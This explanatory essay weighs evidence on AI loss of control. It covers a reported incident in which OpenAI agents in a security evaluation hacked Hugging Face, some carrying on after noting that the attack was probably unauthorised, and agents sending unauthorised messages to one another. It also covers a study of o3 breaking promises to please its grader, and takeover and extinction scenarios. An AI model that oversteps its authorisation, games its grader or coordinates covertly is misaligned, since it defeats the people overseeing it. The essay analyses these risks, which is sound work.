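OpenAI calls the July incident a "warning shot" but also gives the best evidence that such faults can be fixed. It built a test of how often a model would try to break into computer systems during this kind of evaluation, and the rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT's users get. The company also found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It has since paused some training and is teaching models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. People who expect step-by-step improvement can cite all of this as an example of trial and error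 working.

In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar considers the hack more a systems problem than an alignment problem and objects to accounts that describe the agents as if they had human feelings. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, said that the model "was doing what it was asked". *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face* disputes this. Stamos is right that OpenAI had told the agents to hack something, but some of them noted in their reasoning that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised, and then carried on. Clearer instructions might not have stopped them.

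Pessimists reply that OpenAI has mostly contained the problem rather than fixed it. Mowshowitz, writing as Zvi in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, says that better safeguards will not be enough as models improve, that the training itself has to change, and that nobody knows how to change it. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* expresses concern that the company confuses treating the symptoms of misalignment with reducing it. The hundredfold improvement, for example, came from changing the model's instructions and surroundings, not its training. That is a large gain when the company can shut down an agent that misbehaves, but it would be much less reassuring if an AI needed to succeed only once.

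Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that within another six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group running inside an AI company, though she was not predicting a takeover by then. Such a group could recruit newer models, weaken the company's security and gradually take over the development of AI. Once governments and armies depended on those systems, it could seize power.

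The "50%" is a loose measure. The agents went much further than earlier ones in scale, cooperation and ambition, but they made no progress towards running power stations or commanding an army. Cotra also says that these agents made little effort to hide from humans and that later ones could hide better, so there may not be another warning this clear. That point is more relevant to whether people could correct a failure.

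The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, accepted parts of both readings. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026 Incident* (2026), it said the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic security practices. It was more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. Bengio, who chaired the February report and co-chairs the panel, said the three conditions for loss of control had now come together in a real system.

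The two documents define loss of control differently, so this doesn't necessarily reverse the February finding. The panel means that humans can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI. The February report meant that regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly, and in July OpenAI did regain it. The panel's brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* repeated that AI wasn't yet capable enough for a severe loss of control, but it cited the February report for this, so it isn't a new judgement made after the July incident.

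### Models that learn to please their grader

During training, an automated grader scores a model's answers. Whenever the grader rewards the right thing, a model that seeks its approval behaves just like a model with the intended goals. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, teaching one that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and teaching the other the reverse.

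They then gave each copy a task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

More training made the model much more sensitive to what it thought the grader wanted. The same tendency rose on average across 14 coding tests, though the amount varied by test. The researchers trained these beliefs into the models because a model that read them in a prompt might suspect it was being tested. They think the documents also drew attention to honesty in general, which would have lowered the rate of broken promises in both copies. The researchers used versions of o3 without safety training, so the results may not hold for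 a released model.

Soares worries most about stray drives, while Christiano worries that AI systems will pursue reward. The study favours Christiano's account, as does the July incident, in which most of the attackers were trying to satisfy a scorer. But OpenAI believes the unauthorised messaging grew out of training in which agents were supposed to work together. Nobody had chosen to make agents help strangers with other tasks, so that behaviour looks more like one of Soares's stray drives. Current training therefore seems to produce both reward-seeking and stray drives.

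The 9% figure means that a developer who rewards honesty gets an honest model nine times out of ten, but that honesty depends on the model believing that a grader is watching and will reward it. Højmark and colleagues point out that reward-seeking fails when people most need a model to be aligned, because oversight is then absent or no longer has any leverage. Oversight of an AI that could take control would have the same problem.

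### Whether present flaws predict those of a superintelligence

The February report found too little evidence to say whether today's abilities and tendencies would lead to a loss of control. Studies since then give some reason to expect the flaws to persist. During one training run that contributed to the model behind most of the July attack, attempts to probe off-limits systems and message other agents became more common. Højmark and colleagues expect more reward-seeking as companies do more reinforcement learning, because working out what the grader rewards helps a model score well on almost every task. They argue that the usual remedy, training on more varied examples, may not remove reward-seeking, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards scores as well as one that shares its developers' aims.

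There are also reasons to doubt the comparison with a superintelligence. Researchers noticed these faults, measured them and traced some to particular kinds of training, which they could not have done a few years ago. A company that rewarded agents for stopping when a task is impossible would remove one of the main causes of the July incident. All this evidence comes from models built for today's tests with today's methods, which developers may replace.

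The evidence therefore supports MIRI's claim about goals better than its claim that nobody could correct them. Developers have repeatedly trained systems that do things the developers did not want, but in the cases made public so far, they could stop these systems because the agents were clumsy and depended on the company's computers. The UN panel says it is an open question whether safeguards designed today will work once agents can understand them and plan around them. On this evidence, someone could reasonably put the chance of losing control of a superintelligence built soon well above 50%, but an estimate of 95% requires confidence that neither training nor AI monitors will improve fast enough.

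### Why a machine economy might kill people

Soares expects extinction mainly as a side effect. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he argues that an AI completely indifferent to people would use the energy stored in plants and animals, and would freeze the Earth if it enclosed the Sun to collect its light. He compares people to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the invention of the car. Many of the remaining horses are alive because some people like them. He thinks getting an AI to like humans even slightly is almost as hard as solving alignment completely.

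Greenblatt agrees that an AI with no motive to keep people alive would end up killing everyone, but he doubts an AI would completely lack that motive. An AI expanding its industry could build shelters and pause while it moved people into them. He thinks this would probably delay the AI by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so even a very weak motive could be enough.

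He puts the chance of such a motive at about 85%, and the chance that it would not be enough at about 20%. It might fail because the AI is extremely impatient, because several AIs are racing one another, or because the AI never gets round to such a minor priority. The chance that a small motive exists and suffices is therefore 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, or about 70%. He also gives perhaps a 30% chance of a stronger motive, which improves the odds a little.

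| Cause of death after a takeover | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | A further 10% chance that a high fraction of people die |
| AI wants to kill people, or to change them beyond recognition | 4% | A further 4% chance that many people die |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |
| **All causes** | **About 25%** | **About 35% of people die on average if humanity survives** |

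The average share of people who die is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.51, or about half. In a later comment, Greenblatt raised the chance that industrial expansion causes something like extinction from 15% to about 25%. If his other figures stayed the same, the total would rise to about a third.

### Whether an AI would spare people

An AI might spare people because it cares slightly about what existing people want, as most humans care about strangers, or because someone else, such as aliens it meets later, might reward it for keeping humans alive. Greenblatt also includes "acausal" trade, in which an AI does a favour for beings it can never contact because it expects beings that reason the same way to do favours for it. In the comments he gave a 35% chance that an AI would care enough for its own reasons, and a 75% chance that trade would give it an incentive, provided that it cared about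 such trade and nobody offered more for a different outcome. Much of his case for survivors therefore depends on bargains with beings that nobody has detected. A reader who gives those bargains no weight should put the chance of extinction well above 25%.

One commenter objects that a tiny share of the universe is still a lot. A billionth of the galaxies within reach could be a whole galaxy, and an AI that wanted anything else more would use the galaxy for that, just as a shopper who prefers peaches to apples does not set aside 1% of the budget for apples. Greenblatt replies that caring can work differently, since most people would not kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy, however many uses they had for one. This shows that such caring is possible, but the only example is humans, who were not produced by AI training.

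The agents that refused to attack Hugging Face are weak evidence for Greenblatt's view. Models pick up some human scruples from training, and some act on them even when much of the group doesn't. But those agents couldn't stop the others, and people would survive a takeover only if the AI that ended up in charge had those scruples and kept them as it changed.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as survival. Soares told Christiano he thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans. Such an AI might fill the world with an improved imitation of humans, which Soares would count as death. Greenblatt does not count it as death if an AI turns people into digital minds with their consent, or in a way they would accept on reflection. A reader who thinks a digital copy is not a living human would have to raise Greenblatt's estimate of extinction.

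Christiano put the chance that a takeover kills billions of people nearer 50% than 99%. He thought the most likely cause was war between AI systems, in which a few days' delay to protect humans would barely set back the AIs as a group but could decide which of them won. He called Soares's models of AI psychology "wildly overconfident". Soares answered that he had not thought much about the question, and that he was not claiming with high confidence that humanity would be denied a small future on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo. He regards either outcome as a loss of nearly everything worth having, but neither would be extinction, which is what Thompson asked him about.

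Several commenters think Greenblatt's 5% for the takeover itself is too low. They argue that an AI only slightly more capable than humanity would be threatened by missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, and could remove those threats by killing nearly everyone. Greenblatt points out that human coups usually kill only a small part of the population and that an AI could build up power slowly without provoking resistance. The commenters reply that coup leaders need people to govern and countries to trade with, and that an AI with its own robots would need neither.

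### What the ten-year limit adds

Greenblatt counts deaths for 300 years after a takeover, while Soares's period ends in 2036. An AI could kill people quickly to win a conflict, but if it only wanted to prevent resistance, it could stop once the survivors were harmless, perhaps leaving a few thousand people in remote places. Industrial expansion would leave no survivors if it made the planet too hot or too cold to live on, but the AI would first have to build an enormous industry.

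How long that takes depends on how fast machines can build more machines. Suppose an AI starts with 1% of today's industrial capacity, and the Earth becomes uninhabitable when the AI's industry is a thousand times as large as today's. The AI's industry would have to double about 17 times. If it doubles every month, that takes less than a year and a half, so a takeover in early 2035 would still leave enough time. If it doubles every six months, that takes eight and a half years, and the takeover would have to happen by about April 2028.

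These figures are also invented, but they illustrate how much the third factor in Soares's estimate depends on the AI's industrial capacity as well as its motives. Someone who agrees with him that the AI would not care about people at all should expect it to kill everyone eventually. To expect that by October 2036, they must also believe the AI would either hunt down the last survivors or expand its industry far faster than any human economy has grown.
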